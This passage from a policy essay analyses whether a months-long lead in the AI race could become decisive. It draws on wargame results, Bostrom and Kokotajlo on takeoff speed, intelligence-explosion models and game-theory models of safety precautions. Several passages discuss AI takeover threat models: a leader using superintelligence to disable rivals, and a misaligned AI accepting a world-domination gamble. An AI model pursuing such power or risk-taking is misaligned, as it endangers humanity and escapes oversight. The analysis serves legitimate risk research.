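Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed in the late 2010s, is more fully documented. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Four teams represent two governments and two technology companies, for example the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its AI research, openly or in secret, before it knows what the others have chosen.

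Teams research their way up through four levels to what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that gets there can deploy its system, and a dice roll then helps decide whether the system is safe.

Most games had 8–12 players, though five at conferences had 20–60. The groups included AI companies, think tanks and university courses. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and at least 39 games included some people working or training in those fields. All five conferences were part of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

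No team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. Facilitators explicitly gave the deploying team this choice in almost every game. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then put most of their research into capabilities and hurriedly added safety work near the end.

Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together. When they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement, typically one with a lot of research capacity. Each team secretly told the facilitator whether it would comply, and cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification.

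When players did pause before the final level of AI, the result was frequently better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think such pauses often prevented catastrophe by allowing time to check the AI's safety before capabilities went too far, though they add that this caution may be less realistic. Even when everyone kept an agreement, the facilitator typically still rolled dice to decide the ending. The decision in *AI 2027* comes late, with a rival close behind, and no team in these games held back at that point.

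Leads were not secure either. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one bloc surprisingly often led in AI research while the other led in hacking, so a single theft could wipe out an advantage built over several turns. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the front-runner to stop it from finishing. A leader that pauses after announcing how far ahead it is would give its rival a motive and more time for such an attack. The calculations in the first section don't account for this.

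The facilitators also became more accepting of China winning the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. In the terms of the first section, they came to put g, the harm from a rival winning and keeping control of its AI, well below the harm from a global catastrophe. They had also seen players portray China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States. But most players came from Europe and America, so their portrayals are evidence of how Westerners imagine the Chinese government and can't offset Anthropic's figures on real Chinese companies.

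### How the rules shape the results

Some of these results follow from the game's rules. Each turn lasts two years and all the teams' moves take effect together, so a two-month lead usually doesn't show up. Two teams often reached the final level in the same turn, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as winners taking all instead of one winner taking all. With shorter turns, some of these ties might have been leads. The games therefore can't show whether a lead of two months, or even 12 months, is enough.

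The designers also built part of the race into the game. They made companies move ahead of governments unless governments acted early, and they set progress faster than they expected so that players would feel how quickly things might change. Real progress then turned out closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. Each team has victory conditions, although all the teams can lose together. Players who have spent most of a day's session working towards an advanced AI may also want to see what happens when they switch it on, and a bad dice roll does no real harm.

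The findings also rely partly on memory, because the three facilitators had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' free-form actions and wrote the paper. They acknowledge that all this may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Statements such as "defections are common" are experienced people's impressions and are not a sound basis for estimating probabilities.

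The refusal to delay deployment is harder to dismiss. It happened in every game, even though many of the players already worried about AI risk and should have been more willing to delay than ordinary executives. Still, it shows only that people who know the danger can persuade themselves to deploy under competitive pressure. It doesn't show how often real companies would do so.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises fix more of the story in advance. Participants play the senior members of the National Security Council, face a prepared crisis and recommend a response to the President. RAND reported on four runs of a single scenario. Repeating the same crisis makes it easier to see how much the recommendations depend on the participants. But the exercise ends with the recommendation, so it can't show whether the rival would have caught up.

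### Whether anyone would spend a larger lead

Supporters and critics of a larger lead disagree about what would happen once someone had one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that extending America's lead would provide more time to manage risks and more leverage in international negotiations.

Gwern argues in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that if the United States wins the AI race by a year or two and then stands by while China catches up, it has gained little that lasts. Gwern also suspects that the racers may create the race they say they want to avoid, since winning is easy when the other side isn't racing. Because a rival may catch up, a leader that plans to use its lead for safety work must either finish that work and make it useful to everyone before the rival arrives, or use its advantage to stop the rival, which is a much more aggressive plan.

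Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes American restrictions on China's access to chips and expertise under President Biden partly to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that even some people who think powerful AI can be safe worry that talk of a race will push AI developers towards dangerous choices.

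The two sides are partly talking about different policies. A country can widen its lead by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down. Speeding up brings dangerous capabilities closer, so part of the time the country gains over its rival comes out of its time to prepare. Better security and limits on distillation slow the rival without this drawback. Most of Anthropic's proposals are of this kind, which is a reasonable answer to the charge that seeking a lead must accelerate AI.

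Export controls aren't a complete answer, because the rival can respond. In around a third of the more recent Intelligence Rising games, the Chinese side invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, mainly to get compute. A country that feels shut out may also put more money into its own chips, though Anthropic sees little evidence that China's efforts will catch up. So export controls could lengthen the lead and still make the period more dangerous.

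Whether a leader would use its lead time for safety depends on who is competing with whom. When governments in Intelligence Rising left companies mostly alone, Western companies tended to get ahead of Chinese ones but often still neglected safety, because they were also racing each other. In Anthropic's good scenario, several American laboratories are at the frontier together. Harms's objection to *AI 2027* therefore applies here too. A two-year national lead over China does not protect a company whose closest rival is American.

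The US can use its national lead to pause only if something slows all the leading American companies together. Amodei was attempting this in September 2026 when he called for democracies to slow down as far as their lead allows. Kokotajlo now favours starting with American regulation and then inviting China to match it, partly because he thinks slowing America would slow China too. The two men still disagree about how much of the lead should be left at the end.

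## When months of lead become a decisive gap

Arguing over how much of a lead to keep makes sense only if a few months can turn into a large advantage, which they can't in most industries. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) calls the belief that AI is different "AI monotheism". On that view, whoever first builds artificial general intelligence either locks in a permanent advantage or builds a misaligned model that kills everyone.

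The fourth premise of the rule for pausing holds only if a lead of a few months grows into a large difference in capability, and that difference then gives the leader power over rivals.

### Bostrom's comparison of the gap with the takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 5 compares the gap between the leading project and the next with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish it before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. If it lasts several months, either outcome is possible.

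To see how large such gaps usually are, Bostrom took six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

| Technology | Approximate gap between the first country and the second |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
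| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months |

In many of these cases the second country had help from spies or published research. Gaps of this size would be decisive if takeoff lasted weeks and unimportant if it lasted decades. But none of the six technologies could improve itself, so the gaps could not widen on their own.

Bostrom thinks the gap between two AI projects could widen, just as the distance between two cyclists on a steep hill grows once the first is over the top. In his example, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. The leader's AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover", where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover, and can use that time to disable the follower's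 project.

The same example is much less clear-cut with a lead of two months. When the leader finishes, the follower is ten months into its own takeoff, so it is a month past the crossover and needs two more to finish. *AI 2027* describes a similar case. Its takeoff lasts nine months, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December, and DeepCent is two or three months behind in the second half.

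In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, KatjaGrace pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they came as a surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and at 10,000 times it would have only a modest share of world output.

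Christiano thought the most realistic route to a decisive gap was a sudden change in the kinds of resources that matter. If AI research went from a minor activity to the most valuable one in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He added that the change would hardly matter if it were slow, and that he didn't think a fast one was very likely.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

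Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post that even a soft takeoff, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, could lead to a decisive strategic advantage. He thought that for much of history a country 30 years ahead in technology could not have conquered everyone else, but that from the Industrial Revolution onwards it plausibly could have. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, 30 years becomes somewhere between four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common, and a company that kept its discoveries to itself might hold one for a few years.

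In his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew the last step, in which he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, rivals will need less than four months to find 300 ideas, so the same secrets will give the leader a much shorter lead.

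Kokotajlo compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This corresponds to a race in which every company makes all its own discoveries and keeps them secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The first car then gets slightly further ahead in distance but loses most of its lead in time.

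One reader who reviewed Kokotajlo's original post thought the flaw shifted the conclusion but the core claim still held. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but he now thought his argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to keep a lead. When another reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo answered "maybe".

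By his numbers, thirty years at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, and so is three years at 1,000 ideas a year. If his conjecture about the necessary lead is right, a decisive gap is always about 3,000 ideas. A leader that starts with 300 secret ideas and gets most of its later progress from public research will stay far below that. A leader that makes all its own progress keeps its three-year lead, which is worth 3,000 ideas at the faster pace. Whether a lead becomes decisive therefore depends mainly on how much of its progress the leader makes itself and keeps secret.

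That share could rise steeply once AIs do the research. Kokotajlo guesses that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably be enough. One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, argues that once AIs do all the work, human employees won't know the important secrets and human spies won't be able to get hired.

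This is a reasonable argument about research secrets, but it doesn't rule out distillation. A company could prevent distillation by refusing to sell access to its model, but it would give up revenue it could have spent on chips and might lose to competitors who do sell.

### How the gap grows in the formulas

Suppose the follower moves along the same path as the leader, L months later, without copying or stealing anything. The gap in capability then depends on the shape of the path.

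Let A be capability. If it grows exponentially at rate g, the leader is always ahead by the same ratio:

A(t) / A(t − L) = e^(gL).

If capability doubles every six months, a two-month lead makes the leader's AI 26% more capable than the follower's, and it will still be 26% more capable in ten years. A short lead therefore becomes decisive only if the growth rate itself rises, however fast growth already is.

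A simple formula with this property is hyperbolic growth, A = 1/(T − t), where T is a fixed date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A year before T, capability needs six months to double, then three months, then six weeks. The ratio between leader and follower is now

(T − t + L) / (T − t).

The ratio increases as T approaches, even though the lead in months never changes:

| Time left before T | 2-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
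|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.17 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 month | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 week (a quarter of a month) | 9 | 25 | 49 |

Relative to the time remaining, a two-month lead with a week to go is larger than a six-month lead with a month to go. The claim that small leads become decisive rests on this arithmetic.

The formula gives infinite capability at T, which is impossible, so real growth must slow before then. Where it slows determines how large the gap can get. Suppose capability stops growing at the level the leader reaches one month before T, which is 12 times its level a year before T. With a two-month lead, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's peaks at 3, when the leader reaches that limit. A month later the follower has half the leader's capability, and after another month it has caught up.

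Under these assumptions, the follower always reaches the limit L months after the leader. A higher limit makes the gap larger but doesn't give the leader more time alone at the limit. A leader two months ahead would have to use its advantage during those two months, such as by stopping the follower, or the advantage would disappear.

### What two months contain in AI 2027

In August 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's research multiplier is 25, so it makes 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months. The multiplier excludes compute, which supplies about half of normal progress and still grows at its usual pace. Overall progress is therefore (25 + 1)/2 = 13 times as fast as normal, which amounts to 26 months of progress in two months. That is about the distance from the first ChatGPT, in November 2022, to the models of January 2025.

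Even 26 months overstates how far behind DeepCent is. DeepCent is where OpenBrain was in June, when OpenBrain's multiplier was only 10. If the multiplier rose at a steady percentage rate from 10 to 25, OpenBrain made about 33 months of algorithmic progress over those two months, or 17 months of progress overall.

By October, when the committee votes, OpenBrain's multiplier has risen from 25 to 50 and then to 70. The most recent two months contain roughly 90 months of algorithmic progress, or 46 months of overall progress. The lead that worries the committee is still two months, as it was in August, but it represents more than two and a half times as much progress. A two-month lead could therefore be negligible at one point and decisive a few months later.

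However, a lead can't exceed the progress left to make. *AI 2027* explains the multiplier with an example in which human researchers would run into diminishing returns and physical limits after another 5–10 years. AIs with a multiplier of 100 would reach the same limits in 18–37 days. Ninety months is seven and a half years, which falls within that 5–10 year range, so such a limit could already restrict OpenBrain's lead in October. In the race ending, Agent-4 gets past its design's limits by building a successor that works quite differently. We can only guess whether another design will be available when the current one reaches its limits.

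The speed of the whole takeoff is a guess too. Kokotajlo's team thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. At a fifth of the speed, the nine-month takeoff would last almost four years, and DeepCent's two-month lag would hardly matter.

### How fast and how far software could go

Forethought has published the best-developed models of an intelligence explosion. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AIs took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Each software improvement would speed up the next, but new ideas would also get harder to find. They conclude that the feedback could overcome these diminishing returns.

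They measure the balance with a number, r. It is how many times the efficiency of software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The number also determines what happens to a lead:

- If r is below 1, progress slows down and the ratio between leader and follower shrinks towards 1.
- If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays the same.
- If r is above 1, growth keeps speeding up and the ratio rises.

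The formula A = 1/(T − t) is an extreme case of the third kind, in which ideas don't get harder to find at all. If r is 2, capability follows 1/(T − t)² and the ratios in the table are squared, so one month before T, a two-month lead gives a ratio of 9. But starting from the same growth rate, a lower r puts T further in the future, so the higher ratio doesn't mean that harder research makes for a bigger gap. The later T also leaves more time for something else to intervene.

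*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later Forethought paper, adds two unknowns: how much research speeds up when AIs first take it over, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. It estimates a roughly 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

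At three times the normal speed, a two-month lead contains six months of ordinary progress, and at ten times it contains 20 months. Progress would peak above its average for the year, but the August figure in *AI 2027*, 13 times the normal speed, would still be in the upper part of Forethought's range if it lasted a whole year. On the central estimate, a two-month lead would be comparable to a lead of about six months today. That may be worth a lot of money, but it is hard to see how it would let anyone rule the world.

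The weakest input is the distance to the limits. Davidson says in the paper's comments that he interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the results. He calls the estimates especially speculative and accepts that the paper should have used a much wider range. A wider range would raise the probability of a very dramatic explosion, so the 20% is probably too low.

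The models' results are also sensitive to how much research depends on experiments. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. They speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because coding is no longer the bottleneck. If experiments need scarce chips, even a huge number of excellent researchers may add little.

If software progress stalls, an explosion could still come from hardware. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes one feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which it also helps build the factories that make them. These loops might start more gradually but still become very fast. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, but one involving the whole chip industry would be spread over many countries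 and industries. The fourth premise is therefore strongest if nearly all the progress comes from software, inside one company's data centres.

### Factories, armies and adoption

A better model gives no advantage over a rival until someone uses it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that putting AI to use is slow. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt them. Adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws can change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them.

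In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. The United States overtook Britain before the First World War largely because it had many engineers who could put new machinery to use across its industries. Germany led in some of the most advanced science of the time but gained less. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model will matter much less than how well each country uses models that are nearly as good.

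The reply is that a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could help redesign the factory. It could plan the conversion, write the software, train the workers and direct the robots. A government that feared defeat would also accept risks that an ordinary company would not. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this assumes vastly superhuman AI, which they doubt will arrive. The objection is therefore stronger against the kind of moderate speed-up Forethought considers most likely than against the extreme one in *AI 2027*.

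Even with superhuman managers, physical growth takes time. If each country's robot factories double in number every year and the leader starts building two months earlier, it will have only 12% more factories. The leader's robots may also be better, but its ninefold advantage in software a week before T doesn't become a ninefold advantage in tanks.

The same calculation helps assess another route to dominance. Forethought's paper on outgrowing the rest of the world, which presents its conclusions as tentative, examines whether the leading country in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. One reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that controlling more than half of world output would probably be enough to win by brute force, though a smaller advantage might be enough. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so its economy would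 have to triple relative to the rest of the world's to reach half.

In the hyperbolic formula, a leader two months ahead reaches a ratio of 3 one month before T, when the economy has just doubled in a single month. With a two-year lead, the ratio reaches 3 when the economy has just doubled in a year. In general, reaching that ratio requires the economy to double in half the length of the lead. Doubling in a year would be extraordinarily fast for a national economy, and doubling in a month is far harder to believe. The reader who expected leaks to disappear gave a similar estimate of the head start needed: "Years definitely, months maybe".

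That reader also assumed that nobody would physically attack the leading country or impose a very strong trade embargo on it. The Forethought paper sets military intervention aside as well. But rivals who saw themselves being outgrown would have strong reason to consider an attack or an embargo. A company would also face a threat from its own government. Christiano thought that a firm that became economically dominant would probably have many of its assets confiscated long before it could take anyone else's. Kokotajlo replies in his review that a company could gain control of a government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism, using much better technology than other lobbyists have.

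### Cyberattack and nuclear weapons

Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays because an attacker can use new software almost as soon as it exists. Officials in *AI 2027* worry that a six-month lead might be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The leader could also become less vulnerable to theft and spying if its AIs handle its security and are better than the rival's attackers.

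The American cyberattacks that follow the theft of Agent-2 fail partly because China has disconnected its main AI site from outside networks. This shows what a prepared defender might do, but it is weak evidence about an attack by a superhuman model, because the best American model at that point is still slightly worse than the best human hackers. In the 2014 reading group, Christiano thought a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he would have been surprised if the world were still that unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

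Countries with nuclear weapons have a further defence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence) notes that complete power over the world would probably require a way round mutual assured destruction, which it calls "a high bar", and lists several possible "superweapons" that might clear it. Until one of them works, a country that has lost the AI race can still threaten to destroy the winner's cities, even if its electricity grid has been knocked out too. Anyone trying to develop, build and deploy such a weapon within two months would face all the physical delays that slow down factories.

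*My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues the opposite, using the example of nuclear weapons. A country that has them a year before its rival can either win automatically or give up its advantage and spend decades in a cold war. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union in 1947 for this reason. Scott Alexander thinks true superintelligence would give a similarly decisive strategic advantage. It would be more tempting to use because it might allow a bloodless change of government in the rival country.

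The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months and did not use it to take over the world. It isn't clear that it could have. One member of the reading group thought that an early attack on Soviet cities might have given the Americans world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Americans probably also held back because they were unsure of success and unwilling to kill so many people.

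A government two months ahead in AI would face similar doubts and have far less time to overcome them. Such doubts may not deter a misaligned model. Another member of the reading group pointed out that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, but an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

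## How a lead changes the care developers take in game-theory models

Before anyone has won the race, a developer that is well ahead has time to take precautions, while one with a rival close behind may drop them. Economists and political scientists study this with models in which each developer picks the option that serves it best, given what the others do. In these models the rival reacts to the size of the lead and to what the leader does with it, whereas the rule for pausing treats the rival's behaviour as fixed.

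### The precipice model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that several later papers extend. A number of teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c (not the lead lost per month of pause) and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

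A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. e is the same quantity as g in the first section, a team's loss when a rival wins and keeps control of its AI.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader's is higher by Δ. If the leader takes precaution s, the trailing team can win only by taking less than s − Δ. If it goes just below that level, its chance of a safe success is about s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when

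s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader takes exactly this much precaution, or full precaution if Δ/e is above 1. Any more would tempt the trailing team to undercut it, and any less would add risk for no benefit.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 1, the leader's precaution is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving enmity to 0.5 raises precaution to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster to 60%, the same effect as doubling the lead to 0.4 while enmity stays at 1. If export controls doubled the American lead but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader would be no more careful than before.

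The lead is measured in units of capability, where one unit is the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions would take F months, a lead of L months equals Δ = L/F, so a leader two months ahead with ten months of safety work to do has a Δ of 0.2. The leader takes full precautions only if L is at least eF, where e is the level of enmity. At maximum enmity (e = 1), this is the same as the rule for pausing, which requires the lead to cover the whole repair. At lower enmity, the leader can work on safety for longer than its lead because the rival won't accept the risk needed to overtake it.

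The model also makes the fifth premise, that losing to the rival is at least as bad as continuing, look less reassuring. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the trailing team sets its precautions at only 0.2, so its victory would bring an 80% chance of disaster, compared with 60% for the leader's. The leader is therefore right to prefer its own victory, but both teams would do better if both took full precautions. The leader would win safely, and the trailing team's expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. However, the trailing team could then raise its expected payoff to 0.8 by cutting its precautions enough to overtake the leader.

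### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
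|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know each other's capabilities as well, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens much more often than every team being weak. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, full information can be safer than private information.

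Adding teams usually increases the danger too, partly because the gap between the best and second-best teams tends to shrink. Harms argued, against *AI 2027*, that several American companies are close together. If so, Δ is the gap between the first two of them, however far behind China is.

Frontier developers test each other's released models and know roughly where they stand, so they are nearest to the bottom row of the table. But the model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this certainty with a probability. In their version, a number m measures how decisive a small advantage is, and a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

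1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. With d = 0.2, the state in front has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 77% chance if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the precipice model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a state win. States that learn each other's positions compete less if they are far apart, but drop their precautions if they are close. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. They expect m to be low early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the path becomes clear. A two-month lead would then affect behaviour more near the end of the race than at the start.

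Mistakes about the gap can be as harmful as the gap itself. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about missiles it didn't have. The Americans believed they were behind and built their own quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

### When a small lead ends the race

In older work on patents, a tiny lead can have the opposite effect and end the competition. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two firms pursuing the same patent. A firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research, and the patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both firms'. One firm starts slightly earlier, and both know it.

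The follower gives up at once, although with luck it could still have made the discovery first. If both kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where staying in was worthwhile even against a rival. The leader would never quit after that, and the follower, not yet at that point, would lose money by continuing. The follower can foresee that it would eventually have to leave, so it leaves now to save money.

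In another version, each firm chooses whether to take zero, one or two steps in a period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Neither firm sees the other's choice until the period is over. If they are level near the finish, both take two steps. If one is a single step behind, it may gamble on taking two. If it is two steps behind, it quits, and the leader slows to one step per period.

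In the most hopeful view of a comfortable lead, the rival gives up and the leader can take its time. But this depends on the follower being unable to leapfrog the leader. When Fudenberg and colleagues split the research into two stages, a lucky breakthrough in the first could put the follower in front, so it often stayed in the race. A delay in learning about a rival's progress has a similar effect, because the follower can catch up before the leader notices. As that delay shrinks towards zero, the follower competes only if it is level with the leader.

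AI looks much more like the cases with leapfrogging. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of progress late. Stealing model weights can close a gap overnight, and a new training method could put a follower in front. Only one firm can win a patent race, but a company with the second-best AI model can still sell it, and a government that fears falling behind may fund research that would never make a profit. Chinese developers are behind American ones but haven't dropped out. A follower can also gain speed by skipping precautions, and everyone else shares the resulting risk.

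### Followers that gamble

A lead large enough to reassure the leader may make the laggard desperate enough to cut corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners for a chance to win. In that case, the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up.

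A stripped-down calculation with invented numbers shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a laggard that waits is sure to lose, at a cost of e. If it gambles, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses anyway. Gambling is better for it when

e > d / (w + d).

With a 20% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of winning, the laggard gambles if e is above 0.4. If its chance of winning is only 5%, it gambles only if e is above 0.8.

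In this model, a closer race can lead to more care, whereas in the precipice model with known capabilities it always leads to less. A leader that paused and let a hostile rival catch up might therefore make both sides safer, because the rival would no longer need to act recklessly to stay in the race. With a less hostile rival, the same pause could increase the danger, because catching up might persuade the rival to deploy. Plan A's joint slowdown doesn't rely on either effect because it limits what both countries may build.

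*Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that a leader may not reduce overall risk by giving its safety research to whoever overtakes it. Safer methods reduce the risk of any given system, but they can also encourage a competitor to deploy a more dangerous system that it would otherwise have held back. This can cancel or outweigh the safety benefit. The effect is weakest when competitors are already using their riskiest systems, so sharing makes the most sense when the rival will go ahead with or without the research.

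Experiments give some support to the idea that a desperate follower takes more risks. In the two-player game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move takes a player forward by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, so a player one step behind a careful leader can catch up in two unsafe rounds. Volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* faced a similar temptation and took more risks when they were behind. A small set of strategies that respond to the opponent reproduced their behaviour. But in the *Humans Are More Diverse* game, an unsafe move risks a setback only for the player who makes it. If a disaster hit both players, a follower might be more cautious, or might find the gamble more attractive because the leader would also be harmed.

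### Leaders that stop and wait

In the precipice model, each team chooses only once. Real developers can watch a rival and respond, so one can stop in the hope that the other will follow.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's profits but also raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the risk of continuing would outweigh the extra profit even if its rival had stopped. For example, if another month of progress would raise profits by 5%, a firm continues if the risk of disaster is 4% and stops if it is 6%. A firm is willing to stop first because it knows the other will see this and stop too.

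That result requires good information and trust. If news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each thinks the other is probably the kind of firm that never stops. Faster monitoring can do harm at first, because each firm would rather stop second and loses little by waiting for the other when news travels quickly.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh give a leader more options by letting firms restart after pausing. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk depends on how far the best model is ahead of it. In one equilibrium, the leader goes some way past the safe level, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. It may give up its entire lead because it expects both firms to keep to the safe pace once they are level.

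What the leader expects its rival to do after catching up can matter more than the size of the lead. In one numerical example, the leader is at the safe level and the rival is a little behind. If the rival will slow down after catching up, the leader does best to wait for it. If the rival will keep racing, waiting is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races for a gain of about 1.5%. The figures depend on invented profits and risks, but they show that a pause can fail because of the second premise, that the rival does not stop, even when the lead is worth little.

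Two other results are less encouraging. If safety research is far behind, the leader never stops, since the wait would be long and its existing models would stay dangerous throughout. Firms can also gain an advantage by racing in secret. If the safe pace is half speed and rivals learn about new capabilities four months late, a firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of two months of full-speed progress before anyone can respond, as much as OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027*.

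Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds developers up. In Gan's model, three racing companies go from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research compute would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Averaging two ways of doing the calculation, Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for first place and the rest to each company ignoring the harm its speed does to the others. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share falls to 44%.

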